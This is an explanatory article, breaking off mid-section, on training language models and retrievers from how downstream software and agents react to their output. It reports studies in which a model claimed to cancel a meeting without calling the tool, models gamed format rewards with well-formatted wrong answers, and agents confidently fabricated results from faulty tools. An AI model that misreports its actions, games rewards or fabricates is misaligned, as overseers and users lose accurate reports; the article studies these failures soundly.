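# Learning from the Reactions of Downstream AI Agents

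## What changes when software, not a person, reads a model's output?

Until recently, a person was usually the first to read a language model's output. Now much of it goes to other software, such as a format checker, a search engine, or a second model that acts on it. Learning from the reactions of downstream AI agents means treating what that software does next (continuing, repeating the request, or returning an error) as evidence of whether the text was good, and training the first model on that evidence. This extends the older practice of learning from how people behave when they use a search engine or a chatbot. The approach is appealing because software produces these reactions anyway, with almost no extra work, but its weakness is that the text is rarely meant for the software itself.

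Take a small case. Someone asks a chatbot which museums in Vienna are open on Monday evening.

1. A first model turns the question into a search query and wraps it in the format that the search tool expects, often JSON, a plain-text way of writing labelled fields.
2. A parser, meaning a program that splits text into those fields, reads the query. It succeeds or it raises an error. That is the first reaction from software.
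3. The search tool runs the query and returns ten results, or none, or a notice that the server is busy. That is the second.
4. A second model reads the question and the results. It starts on an answer, or it asks for another search in different words. That is the third.
5. The second model finishes its answer, and the person reads it.

Three pieces of software react to the query before the person sees anything, and the person will probably never see the query. If the answer disappoints them, they will complain about the final text, and their complaint won't show whether the query or the reading of the results was at fault.

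The model that wrote the query is the upstream model, meaning the model that produces output for others to use and that its developer hopes to improve. An automated consumer is any software that takes in model output, and the three in this pipeline behave quite differently.

A fixed parser applies the same rule every time and does not interpret meaning. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage and they burn far more*, a write-up of a talk by Chris Clark of the model gateway OpenRouter, lists three ways a tool call (a model's structured request to run a named tool) can go wrong: malformed JSON, an invented tool name, or wrong parameters. A pure format check catches only the malformed JSON, so a well-formed query about museums in Venice passes even if the user asked about another city.

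A tool acts outside the conversation by fetching pages, running code, sending an email or charging a card. Its response therefore depends on the state of the world as well as on the text, and the same query can work one day and fail the next because a server is down. The effects can also be hard to undo, which makes repeating a payment more serious than repeating a search.

A downstream agent, here a second AI model, receives the upstream model's output and acts on it. It responds to the output's meaning, so it can work around a badly worded query, skip irrelevant results or guess at missing information. Its behaviour is therefore more informative than a parser's but less dependable, since the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

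A reaction signal is anything an automated consumer does, after receiving an output, that may reflect the output's quality. Three signals matter most. In an acceptance, the consumer uses the output and continues without asking again. In a retry, it repeats or rewords its request. In a parse failure, it cannot read the output because the output breaks the required format. These signals differ a lot in how strong they are as evidence of quality, and an acceptance can show little more than that the output caused no errors.

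### Reward and proxy

To train on a reaction, a developer first has to turn it into a number. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody needs to write out the ideal answer. What the procedure tries to raise is the expected reward:

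J = Σ p(x) · π(y | x) · R(x, y)

Here x is a request, y is an output, p(x) is how often x comes up, π(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y, and R(x, y) is the average reward for that response. Of these, training changes only π. The sum runs over every request and every possible output, so J is the model's long-run average reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the upstream model answers the Vienna question with one of two queries, and a query gets a reward of 1 if the second model accepts the results and 0 if it sends another request. The upstream model writes "Vienna museum opening hours Monday evening" 70% of the time, and the second model accepts those results half the time, because many of the pages are bare timetables that are awkward to use. It writes "best museums in Vienna" the other 30% of the time, and the second model accepts 90% of those results,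 because travel articles are easy to summarise. Expected reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. Training will shift the upstream model towards the query that returns travel articles, raising expected reward towards 0.9.

The person, meanwhile, is more likely to end up outside a locked museum. The developer used acceptance as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they wanted, and the formula has no term for the person. An imperfect proxy can still be useful, but optimisation favours whatever raises it, even when that doesn't serve the goal.

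### Learning from what people do

Developers first faced this problem with human users. Implicit feedback is evidence of quality inferred from behaviour rather than stated in a rating. Search engines have long used clicks this way. A click suggests that a result looked relevant, though the user may have clicked it only because it was at the top of the page. In a chat, the evidence is in the user's next message. A user who rewords a question probably didn't get what they wanted, and one who writes "could you label the y-axis?" has identified the defect. A developer can use such messages to reward answers that drew praise and penalise those that drew complaints, or can use the content of a complaint to produce a better answer for the model to imitate.

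In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined how well this works, using two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, so many of its users were testing the models and had no task of their own. WildChat comes from a free chat service whose users shared their logs in exchange for access, and its conversations are longer and closer to everyday work. The researchers labelled by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) with four kinds of negative feedback: the user rewords the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for missing information.

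More than half of the user messages in the later turns of a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. This feedback was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled whole conversations, it found only about 36% of the feedback that human labellers had marked, and roughly four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. On inspection, many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A developer who rewarded praised answers without filtering them would reward some of these violations too.

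The training results were mixed. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, Vicuna scored 6.09 before this training. Training on WildChat raised its score to 6.38 when the new answers were based on the question alone, and to 6.86 when they also took the complaint into account.

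On WildBench, whose questions are longer, harder and drawn from real use, the complaint-aware answers lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while fresh answers to randomly chosen conversations raised it to 28.7. The gap was much wider for Mistral, which scored 31.8 with the complaint-aware answers and 56.2 with the fresh ones. The cruder method of promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, though it raised Mistral's when the data came from WildChat.

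The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't isolate this effect. The new answers came from a stronger model than the ones in the logs, which by itself accounts for much of the improvement over the untrained models, and GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so no person judged the final outputs. A safer, narrower conclusion is that a complaint is informative about what one user wanted in one conversation, but much less so about how to answer the next user. People's corrections are still valuable, partly because they come more directly from the person than any other signal.

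Human reactions are also getting scarcer in some kinds of work. In a 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic compared how people produce blog posts and articles with different products. In the chat interface and Cowork, a companion product for longer tasks, the median conversation took 13 rounds, which gave the user a dozen chances to rephrase or correct. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session contained a single human prompt, so any reactions along the way came from software.

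### How much do machines read?

OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to hundreds of different models, classes every API key (the credential a program uses to reach a model) as agentic, human or mixed each month, based on signs such as how often the key's requests call tools and how quickly they follow one another. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), agents used more tokens (words or fragments of words) than people for the first time on 6 February 2026. By the last week of September, agentic keys were using about seven times as many tokens as human keys. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agentic share at 76% of 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier.

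*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, explains that a token count includes both the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. The figures therefore don't show that machines read seven times as much model output as people do. An agent sends its whole context again at every step, including its instructions, the files it has read and the history of its tool calls. In September 2026, just under 90% of agentic tokens were cached input, which the model had already processed, and only about 1% were output or reasoning. For human keys, output and reasoning made up around 12%.

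Models on OpenRouter were apparently still writing more text for human keys than for agentic keys, even as agents dominated the traffic. For every 100 tokens that pass through human keys, about 700 pass through agentic keys. About 12 of the 100 are newly written, compared with about 7 of the 700. This rough estimate uses rounded figures and leaves out the mixed keys, but the rounding would have to be badly off to change the answer.

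Token use is also a poor measure of value. Paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

Request counts give more direct evidence of how often software reads a model's output. For one leading model family on OpenRouter, Clark's figures in SaaStr show that about 55% of requests offered the model tools, that the model used them in 83% of those requests, and that 46% of completions ended in a tool call. Software necessarily receives those completions first. However, these figures don't show the share of tasks that involve tools, since an agent may make many requests to finish one job. They also cover only one model family, on a service that handles about 1% of the world's model traffic by the company's own estimate.

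Anthropic's figures for its own API, through which programs call Claude directly, show a similar pattern, though they measure something different. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. Anthropic (2026) found that automated use still dominated API traffic in November 2025, whereas on the Claude.ai website 45% of conversations were automated and 52% were collaborative. "Automated" here means that the model completed a task with little back-and-forth; a person may well have read the result. Of all these figures, the 46% comes closest to counting outputs that software received first, but it is probably a poor guide to models that people use mainly for conversation.

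### Standing in for a person

Unlike a parser or a tool, a downstream agent in effect represents the person who made the request. It receives the request, judges whether the upstream model's work is good enough for it, and proceeds or asks again, much as the person might have done. The central difficulty is that the agent has only partial information about what the person wants.

In the Vienna example, suppose two people type the same question. One uses a wheelchair and needs step-free access, while the other has an hour to spare and doesn't want to pay for a ticket, but neither mentions this. The second model receives identical words and, without other information, has no basis for treating the two cases differently. Its acceptance depends on the request and the output, A(x, y), while the value to the person is V(x, y, u), where u stands for everything that person wanted but left out. Collecting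 a million more acceptances would give a very precise estimate of A but no information about u.

A person who received the wrong list would reply "no, it has to be wheelchair accessible", the kind of correction that Liu and colleagues counted. An agent can recover some of the missing information by asking the user before it searches or by consulting a record of earlier conversations, and then part of u becomes part of x. It has to guess the rest, so an upstream model that trains on the agent's acceptances learns from those guesses.

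## What do parse failures, retries and acceptances reveal?

A parse failure is the least ambiguous of the three signals because the parser, like the one in the Vienna example, doesn't have to infer what the person wanted. It can still have several causes, and only some of them are errors by the upstream model.

A parse failure can come from broken syntax, such as a missing bracket, or from a model writing a sentence where the software expects a tool call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave a model with half a billion parameters 24 simulated office tasks, and 18% of its actions were prose instead of tool calls. In one case the model said it had cancelled a meeting, but it had not called the tool to do so. Another 5% of its actions were calls that hit the experiment's limit of 32 tokens per reply.

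A limit on output length can outweigh every other influence on a model's score. In Verma (2026), *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the same model scored 0.08% on a set of school maths problems when limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when limited to 1,024.

The parser can be at fault too. Verma also tested tool calling in four model families, and one family wrote its calls in a format that the standard parser couldn't read. The parser accepted about a fifth of that family's outputs as valid, and Verma excluded the family from the comparison. Training on those failures would fit the model to the parser. That may be worth doing if the live service uses the same parser, but the failures aren't evidence that the calls were bad.

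### Valid but wrong, and right but invalid

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how often well-formed output is wrong by measuring validity and correctness separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, which specifies the fields an answer must have and the type of value that goes in each. The researchers first checked whether the model's JSON output fitted the schema, then whether each value matched a reference answer.

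On ordinary text, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON almost every time, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and it got every field right in just under half of its responses. On meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of the values right, while most models still passed the format check at least 80% of the time. One model gave a product's target age range as "25 to 35" when the correct answer was 15 to 35, an error that no format check can catch. The scoring is strict and would mark "United States" wrong where the reference answer is "American", so the true gap between valid format and correct values is probably somewhat smaller.

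An output that fails to parse can still contain the right answer. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave short synthetic puzzles to three models with fewer than two billion parameters and recorded whether each answer was correct, even if the JSON around it was broken. When the prompt simply asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs fitted the schema. Of all outputs, 19.7% had the correct answer: 12.0% were correct and valid, and 7.7% were correct but invalid.

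By these figures, 19.5% of the outputs that parsed were correct (12.0 / 61.5), as were 20% of those that failed to parse (7.7 / 38.5). Over the whole set of puzzles, then, a parse failure carried essentially no information about whether the answer was right.

The average combines tasks with very different results. On two-step arithmetic, 43% of the unparseable outputs contained the right answer, against 10% of the parseable ones, perhaps because a model that writes out its working breaks the format but does the sum better. On true-or-false logic, 14% of the unparseable outputs and 82% of the parseable ones were right. These are weak models on artificial tasks, so the numbers won't apply to a modern coding agent. They do show that unparseable outputs can be right more often than parseable ones, so a developer has to measure the link between format and correctness for each task.

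### Forcing valid syntax

Developers can remove parse failures almost entirely with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Constrained decoding adds a program that tracks which tokens could still lead to valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the schema requires a number after "price", the program blocks a quotation mark and allows a digit.

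Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, over 14 tasks. The models produced valid output between 78.6% and 100% of the time without the constraint, and all five reached 100% with it. The constraint also fixed some content errors. Two models had been writing receipt prices as text, and with the constraint they wrote the correct numbers.

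Other errors passed the automated checks. One task needed two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, and the output was valid because the schema allowed a single call. Another model made both calls and got full marks on the benchmark, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Forcing the format can also damage the content. Under a forced schema, the three models in Ray's puzzles produced valid output every time, but their share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. A second test gave 200 calendar requests to one model with 1.5 billion parameters. It isolates the damage better because every output was valid with or without the constraint. The model booked the right meeting 91.5% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% of the time when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as a valid 180-minute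 booking in response to a request for 30 minutes with Leo.

Format constraints seem to reduce accuracy less in larger models, though the evidence is patchy. Verma found that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one eight-billion-parameter model and by 25.3 points in another. When Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three commercial models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Even one of Ray's three small models gave more correct answers with the constraint.

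Constrained decoding makes parse failures useless as a signal of quality, whatever its effect on content. The decoder guarantees the format, so the failure rate is zero for good and bad outputs alike and reflects only the decoder's settings. Any remaining errors reach the next consumer in valid form. Constrained decoding is usually still a good choice, because broken JSON is unusable.

### Rewarding the format

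The alternative is to train the model to produce the right format by rewarding it. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) has a typical design for maths problems. One check confirms that the response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, and another compares the answer with the known solution. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = a · F + b · C

F is the format score, C is the correctness score, and a and b are weights that the developer chooses.

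Early in training, a model can improve a lot from a reward for format alone. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for format improved about as much over the first 15 training steps as one rewarded for correct answers. Learning the conventions of a mathematical solution accounted for about 85% of the improvement in that phase. The format-only model then barely improved through step 100.

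A model can raise this sum by earning the format term without the accuracy term. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the typical failure, in which the problems are too hard for the model, so it learns to put wrong answers in correctly formatted boxes. The format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero, and the total reward rises as if the model were learning to solve the problems.

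*FrameThinker* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about long videos, reports a variant of this problem. Each action the model took to examine a video risked a format error, while an immediate guess reliably earned the format reward, so the model soon stopped taking actions. The team dropped the format reward because a malformed action already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward.

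To close the loophole, Verma multiplies the two scores, R = F · C, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. But the format reward was added to help models that never get an answer right, and the product gives them no reward. Multiplying therefore suits models that already solve some of the problems.

### What a retry is worth

A retry is stronger evidence of a bad output when the agent rarely retries good ones. Suppose an upstream model sends an agent 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong.

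| | Agent retries | Agent accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The agent retries 60% of the 100 wrong outputs and 5% of the 900 right ones. Because right outputs are so much more common, only 60 of the 105 retries (57%) follow a wrong output. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for a retry, 40 wrong outputs get the full reward and 45 right ones get nothing.

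The 57% also changes as the upstream model improves. Suppose training reduces wrong outputs to 20 in 1,000. An agent with the same habits retries 12 of those and 49 of the 980 right ones, so only about 20% of its retries now follow a wrong output. A developer who measured this share at the start of training and kept using that figure would badly overestimate it by the end.

Noise on this scale doesn't necessarily ruin the training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common training method that compares the rewards of several outputs for the same request. Whether learning goes in the right direction depends on a quantity called Youden's J:

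J = 1 − (share of right outputs rejected) − (share of wrong outputs accepted)

In the example, J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.55. A positive J pushes the model towards right outputs, and a negative J towards wrong ones.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes an experiment with the same error rates. The researchers trained models against unit tests and randomly corrupted the rewards. The peak test score was 0.887 when the reward rejected 5% of right outputs and accepted 40% of wrong ones, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. Each setting had a single run, so the difference may be chance, but the model could clearly learn from a quite unreliable reward.

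But a real agent's mistakes aren't random. Suppose the 60 errors that the agent caught were all empty results, and the 40 it missed were all plausible but wrong figures, which it never catches. For plausible wrong figures, J = 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05. The agent accepts all of them but only 95% of right outputs, so training slightly but consistently favors the wrong figures. The overall value of 0.55 hides this. Such systematic errors are a bigger threat than noise, and collecting more retries doesn't reduce them.

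### Retries that have nothing to do with quality

Some retries happen before any software has checked the output. A connection may time out, or a program may be set to resend any request that gets no reply within ten seconds.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), which describes a dataset for structured output, shows how retries can be misread. A script sent requests to a Claude model with a schema attached and retried in a looser format whenever the provider refused one. This happened 55 times in one run, and an earlier report of the run put the schema rejection rate at 62%. But 45 of the 55 refusals were rate limits, caused by sending requests too quickly, and the provider had rejected the schema in only 10.

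Agents add retries of their own. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted a single fault into the tools that six models used for tasks such as booking travel and managing files. After one timeout, the agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in 21.4% of trials, although the tool was working again by then. There is no matching figure for runs without a fault, so some of those calls may have been part of the task.

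An agent may also repeat a request because of its own weaknesses. When a tool call fails, most agent frameworks add the call and the error message to the transcript that the model reads before its next action. This is meant to make the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan's main experiment tested whether it does, using six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools.

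1. The experiment froze each task just before a mistake. The mistake was a specific faulty call, made by altering a correct one, for example by dropping a required argument. Every model faced the same faulty calls.
2. Gumaan calculated how likely the model was to write that faulty call.
3. The transcript then gained the faulty call and its error message, and Gumaan calculated the probability again.

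In all six models, seeing the failed call made the same call more likely. Gumaan also compared four candidate actions: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call token for token on an average of 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Three models from one family repeated the call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, a fourth model did so on 3%, and the other two never did.

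To find out why, Gumaan added a condition in which the transcript contained the same call followed by a neutral reply, with no sign of success or failure. This splits the change in the call's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) into two parts:

total change = (neutral − before) + (failed − neutral)

The first part is the effect of having the call's text in context, where the model can copy it. The second is the effect of marking the call as a failure. If the models made good use of error messages, the second part would be large and negative. For the largest model, the first part was 11.7 and the second was 2.2, for a total of 13.9, so both made repetition more likely.

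Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeats the names of the tool and the argument. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short Python programs, the error messages discouraged repetition a little, so the models did respond to them, but copying had a far larger effect.

When one of the models worked through tasks freely, deleting failed calls from the transcript raised the share of failed actions that repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%. The model always chose its most likely token, so when it was returned to the situation that had led to a mistake, it made the same mistake again. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the share to 16%, though that improvement is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

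Someone who counts retries could count the same problem many times. In one of Gumaan's logged runs, the model made the same failing call five times in a row. It would be a mistake to treat those calls as five separate pieces of evidence against whichever model supplied the input.

It's unclear how much of this applies to the agents that companies use today. The effect was weaker in the larger models within each family, and Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. In Kraishan's trials, which used much more capable models, agents made three identical calls in a row less than 2% of the time. When they called a tool again, they usually changed the request. A reworded retry is probably better evidence about the upstream output than an exact repeat, because the change shows that the agent responded to something.

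### What an acceptance leaves out

Acceptances are by far the most common signal and the easiest to read too much into. Kraishan's experiment compared how agents reacted when a tool returned an explicit error with how they reacted when it returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. A judge model then labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on what the agent wrote next.

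Agents flagged 91.3% of the explicit errors but only 58.8% of the well-formed wrong values. They also flagged 26.8% of results when nothing was wrong. If we treat flagging as rejection, J for the wrong values is 0.588 − 0.268 = 0.32, well below the 0.55 of the invented example. The agents were judging tools, not another model's writing, and an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. Still, the gap between the two kinds of fault is too large for this to explain. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

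Errors that agents miss also tend to leave no trace later. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. The agents accepted the faulty data the first time they received it, so a log of retries would have shown nothing unusual.

Sometimes an agent accepts a value that it has already marked as doubtful. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on services that returned well-formed but wrong numbers. Without protection, the agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. Attaching a warning to the suspect result lowered that rate only to 70.1%. Many agents mentioned the warning and stated lower confidence, then used the number anyway. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2%.

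An agent that isn't allowed to decline will accept nearly anything, so its acceptance mostly reflects its instructions. Letting it decline makes its acceptances more informative, and so does recording any doubts it states.

### When agents give praise

An agent's stated opinion can be of little use to developers, as *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers collected 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. Both groups of users planned trips, recipes, gifts or how to learn a new skill. GPT-4o classified the feedback in each conversation, and its labels matched a manual check of a sample 98% of the time.

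| Feedback in the conversation | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Positive | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Negative | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, while people did so in 13.6%. A signal that takes the same value 99.6% of the time can't separate good answers from bad ones.

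The praise didn't reflect quality very well either. The simulated users rated the variety of suggestions in the recipe conversations 1.59 out of 2 on average, while human annotators gave the same conversations 0.65.

People talked to a randomly chosen model from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, while the simulated users always talked to a GPT model. Wang and colleagues split the human conversations by model and found that people gave no feedback in 76.5% of those with GPT models and 68.6% of those with other models. The choice of assistant therefore can't account for such a large difference between people and simulated users.

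A more important limit is that these agents were playing people, with prompts that gave them a personal profile and a task. They were polite in nearly every conversation, much as a chat assistant would be. An agent that parses search results in a pipeline has no such role and no reason to be polite, so the 99.6% doesn't necessarily apply to downstream agents in general. It is most relevant to developers who use simulated users as a cheap source of feedback.

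The human figures also need careful reading. Most people here gave no feedback, while Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of later messages, probably because they counted a reworded request as negative feedback.

A further observation can help distinguish each signal's likely meaning from its other possible causes. Several of these observations are tests of the consumer itself, such as sending it outputs with known errors and counting how many it accepts.

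| Signal | Likely meaning | Other causes | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | The output breaks the required format | A token limit cut the output short; the parser doesn't support the model's format | The reason generation stopped; whether a second parser can read the output |
| Retry in the same words | The consumer received nothing it could use | Timeout, rate limit or automatic retry rule; an agent copying its own failed call | Error codes and timing; whether a different agent also retries |
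| Reworded retry | Something in the output was missing or wrong | The agent misread the output or is overcautious | How often the agent retries outputs known to be right |
| Acceptance | The output raised no visible problem | A plausible error; no permission to decline | How many planted errors the agent accepts; whether it stated any doubt |
| Praise from an agent | Very little without a baseline | Politeness; instructions to play a user | How often the agent praises outputs known to be bad |

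## How can records of agents' behaviour become training data?

Search is a good test case because search engines have learned from people's clicks for decades, and agents now issue queries in large numbers. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 14 million real search requests from agents. An agent's search log also contains several reactions to each list of results: the agent opens some documents, ignores others, writes down its interpretation of the results and searches again.

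The upstream model here is a retriever, which picks documents in response to a query, and the downstream agent is the language model that sent the query. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations on one task. Training retrievers on trajectories has produced clear gains, but the labels have rarely come from the agent's behaviour alone.

### How a retriever learns

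Older search methods such as BM25 score a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into vectors, lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Google uses a model of this kind, RankEmbed. A Justice Department exhibit says Google trained it on a sample from one month of search data, while PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* describes the training data as 70 days of search logs plus human quality ratings.

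The usual way to train a dense retriever is contrastive. Each training example has a query, a positive (a document that should rank high) and several negatives (documents that should rank lower). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and the positive, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a negative, and τ is a small constant that makes the loss sensitive to small differences. Suppose τ is 0.02, the positive scores 0.60 and two negatives score 0.58 and 0.50. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If the stronger negative increases to 0.62, just above the positive, the fraction falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.32. Training adjusts the network to move the positive towards the query and the negatives away from it, pushing the highest-scoring negatives hardest.

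The method depends on accurate labels. If a useful document is labelled as a negative, training pushes the retriever away from relevant content. *ARHN* (2026) describes these false negatives as a persistent source of noise.

### Turning a trajectory into labels

*Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents LRAT, a method that takes its labels from what an agent opens and what it writes afterwards.

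1. An agent answers questions. The team ran Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open model built for long research tasks, on 10,000 questions from a dataset called InfoSeekQA. It searched 11.2 million passages using four retrievers in turn: BM25 and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. Each search returned ten documents, but the agent received only the first 64 tokens of each and had to open a document to read the rest.
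2. The team kept the 26,482 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. They dropped 8,137 that ended in a wrong one, along with those that ran past 100 rounds.
3. If the agent opened a document right after a search, that document became a positive for the query. The unopened documents from the same search became negatives.
4. A second language model read what the agent wrote immediately after opening the document and judged whether the agent had used the contents. If not, the document was no longer a positive.
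5. Each remaining positive received a weight based on the length of that piece of reasoning.
6. The team trained the retriever on the resulting 91,713 pairs of queries and documents, using documents from other queries in the same batch as extra negatives.

In one trajectory, for instance, the agent had to find which station merged with Immaculate Heart Radio in 2017. One of its searches returned ten results, and it opened one that mentioned a company called Relevant Radio. The query and the opened document form one candidate pair, and the other nine results are its negatives.

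The weight in step 5 is:

w = (1/μ) · (1 − exp(−ln 2 · l/β))

In this formula, l is the number of tokens the agent wrote after opening the document, and β is the median of those lengths. Dividing by μ, the average of the bracketed term over the whole dataset, makes the average weight 1. The bracketed term is 0.29 for reasoning of half the median length, 0.50 at the median, and 0.75 at twice the median. It never reaches 1, so even an extremely long passage gets less than twice the weight of a median one.

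The idea comes from dwell time, the time a person spends on a page after clicking. The agent did write more after opening documents that contained the evidence for an answer than after opening others. But length also depends on the agent, so if a developer pooled logs from a terse agent and a verbose one, the formula would give the verbose agent's documents too much weight.

### Did the retrievers get better?

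The team trained two retrievers this way, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Multilingual-E5-Large, and gave them to six agents. InfoSeek-Eval has 300 questions of the same kind as the training questions. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 harder questions written by people and uses a different document collection. The table shows the percentage of questions the agents answered correctly before and after the retrievers were trained with LRAT.

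| Agent (parameters) | InfoSeek-Eval, Qwen3 | InfoSeek-Eval, E5 | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3 | BrowseComp-Plus, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Explore (4B) | 40.3 → 55.7 | 47.3 → 49.7 | 13.5 → 15.8 | 15.9 → 15.9 |
| WebExplore (8B) | 52.0 → 68.7 | 60.0 → 63.3 | 21.0 → 27.2 | 25.4 → 29.0 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch (30B) | 52.7 → 68.0 | 56.7 → 68.0 | 17.8 → 23.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 40.0 → 47.0 | 41.7 → 50.7 | 9.0 → 12.1 | 10.8 → 13.1 |
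| MiniMax-M2.1 (229B) | 58.7 → 78.3 | 64.0 → 75.0 | 38.2 → 48.3 | 46.4 → 48.7 |
| GLM-4.7 (358B) | 67.7 → 82.0 | 73.7 → 81.7 | 43.9 → 54.6 | 46.4 → 50.6 |

No result got worse, even though five of the six agents did not help produce the training data. The average gain ranges from 2.6 points (E5 on BrowseComp-Plus) to 14.7 points (Qwen3 on InfoSeek-Eval). Some of the smaller gains could be chance. For example, AgentCPM-Explore's rise from 47.3% to 49.7% is a difference of seven questions out of 300.

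On BrowseComp-Plus, the same agent's searches found the annotated evidence more often with the retrained E5 retriever (32.1%, up from 26.5%), but the agent answered no more questions correctly. A better retriever can't help much if the agent doesn't use the evidence.

The starting point also flatters the method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, later ran Tongyi-DeepResearch with several retrievers under a single setup. On InfoSeek-Eval the agent scored 58.0% with the untrained Qwen3 retriever, 72.0% with the LRAT version and 77.3% with plain BM25, which had no training at all. The trajectories had already hinted at this, since the agent got 7,674 of the 10,000 training questions right with BM25 and only 5,913 with the small Qwen3 model. On these questions LRAT was mostly repairing a weak dense retriever. BrowseComp-Plus is a better advertisement for it: there BM25 scored 31.1%,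 the untrained Qwen3 retriever 32.4% and the LRAT version 43.7%. (These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the two teams' setups differ.)

Zhou and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, using the Qwen3 retriever on BrowseComp-Plus. Labels based only on what the agent opened brought a substantial gain, and the filter and the weights each added to it. The first gain means only that the labels were right often enough to help, because models can learn from quite noisy signals, as the experiment with corrupted unit-test rewards showed. Zhou and colleagues read too much into this gain when they take it as confirmation that unopened documents are reliable negatives.

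### How much came from the agent?

LRAT needs no human relevance labels, but it did use an answer key to keep only trajectories with correct answers. This removed many of the searches in which the agent had gone wrong. LRAT used the key only to select logs, which is different from rewarding a model directly for the agent's final success. A live service has no answer key for most of its users' questions.

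To see how much the key mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained one retriever on 10,000 correct trajectories and another on 10,000 incorrect ones, then tested both on BrowseComp-Plus.

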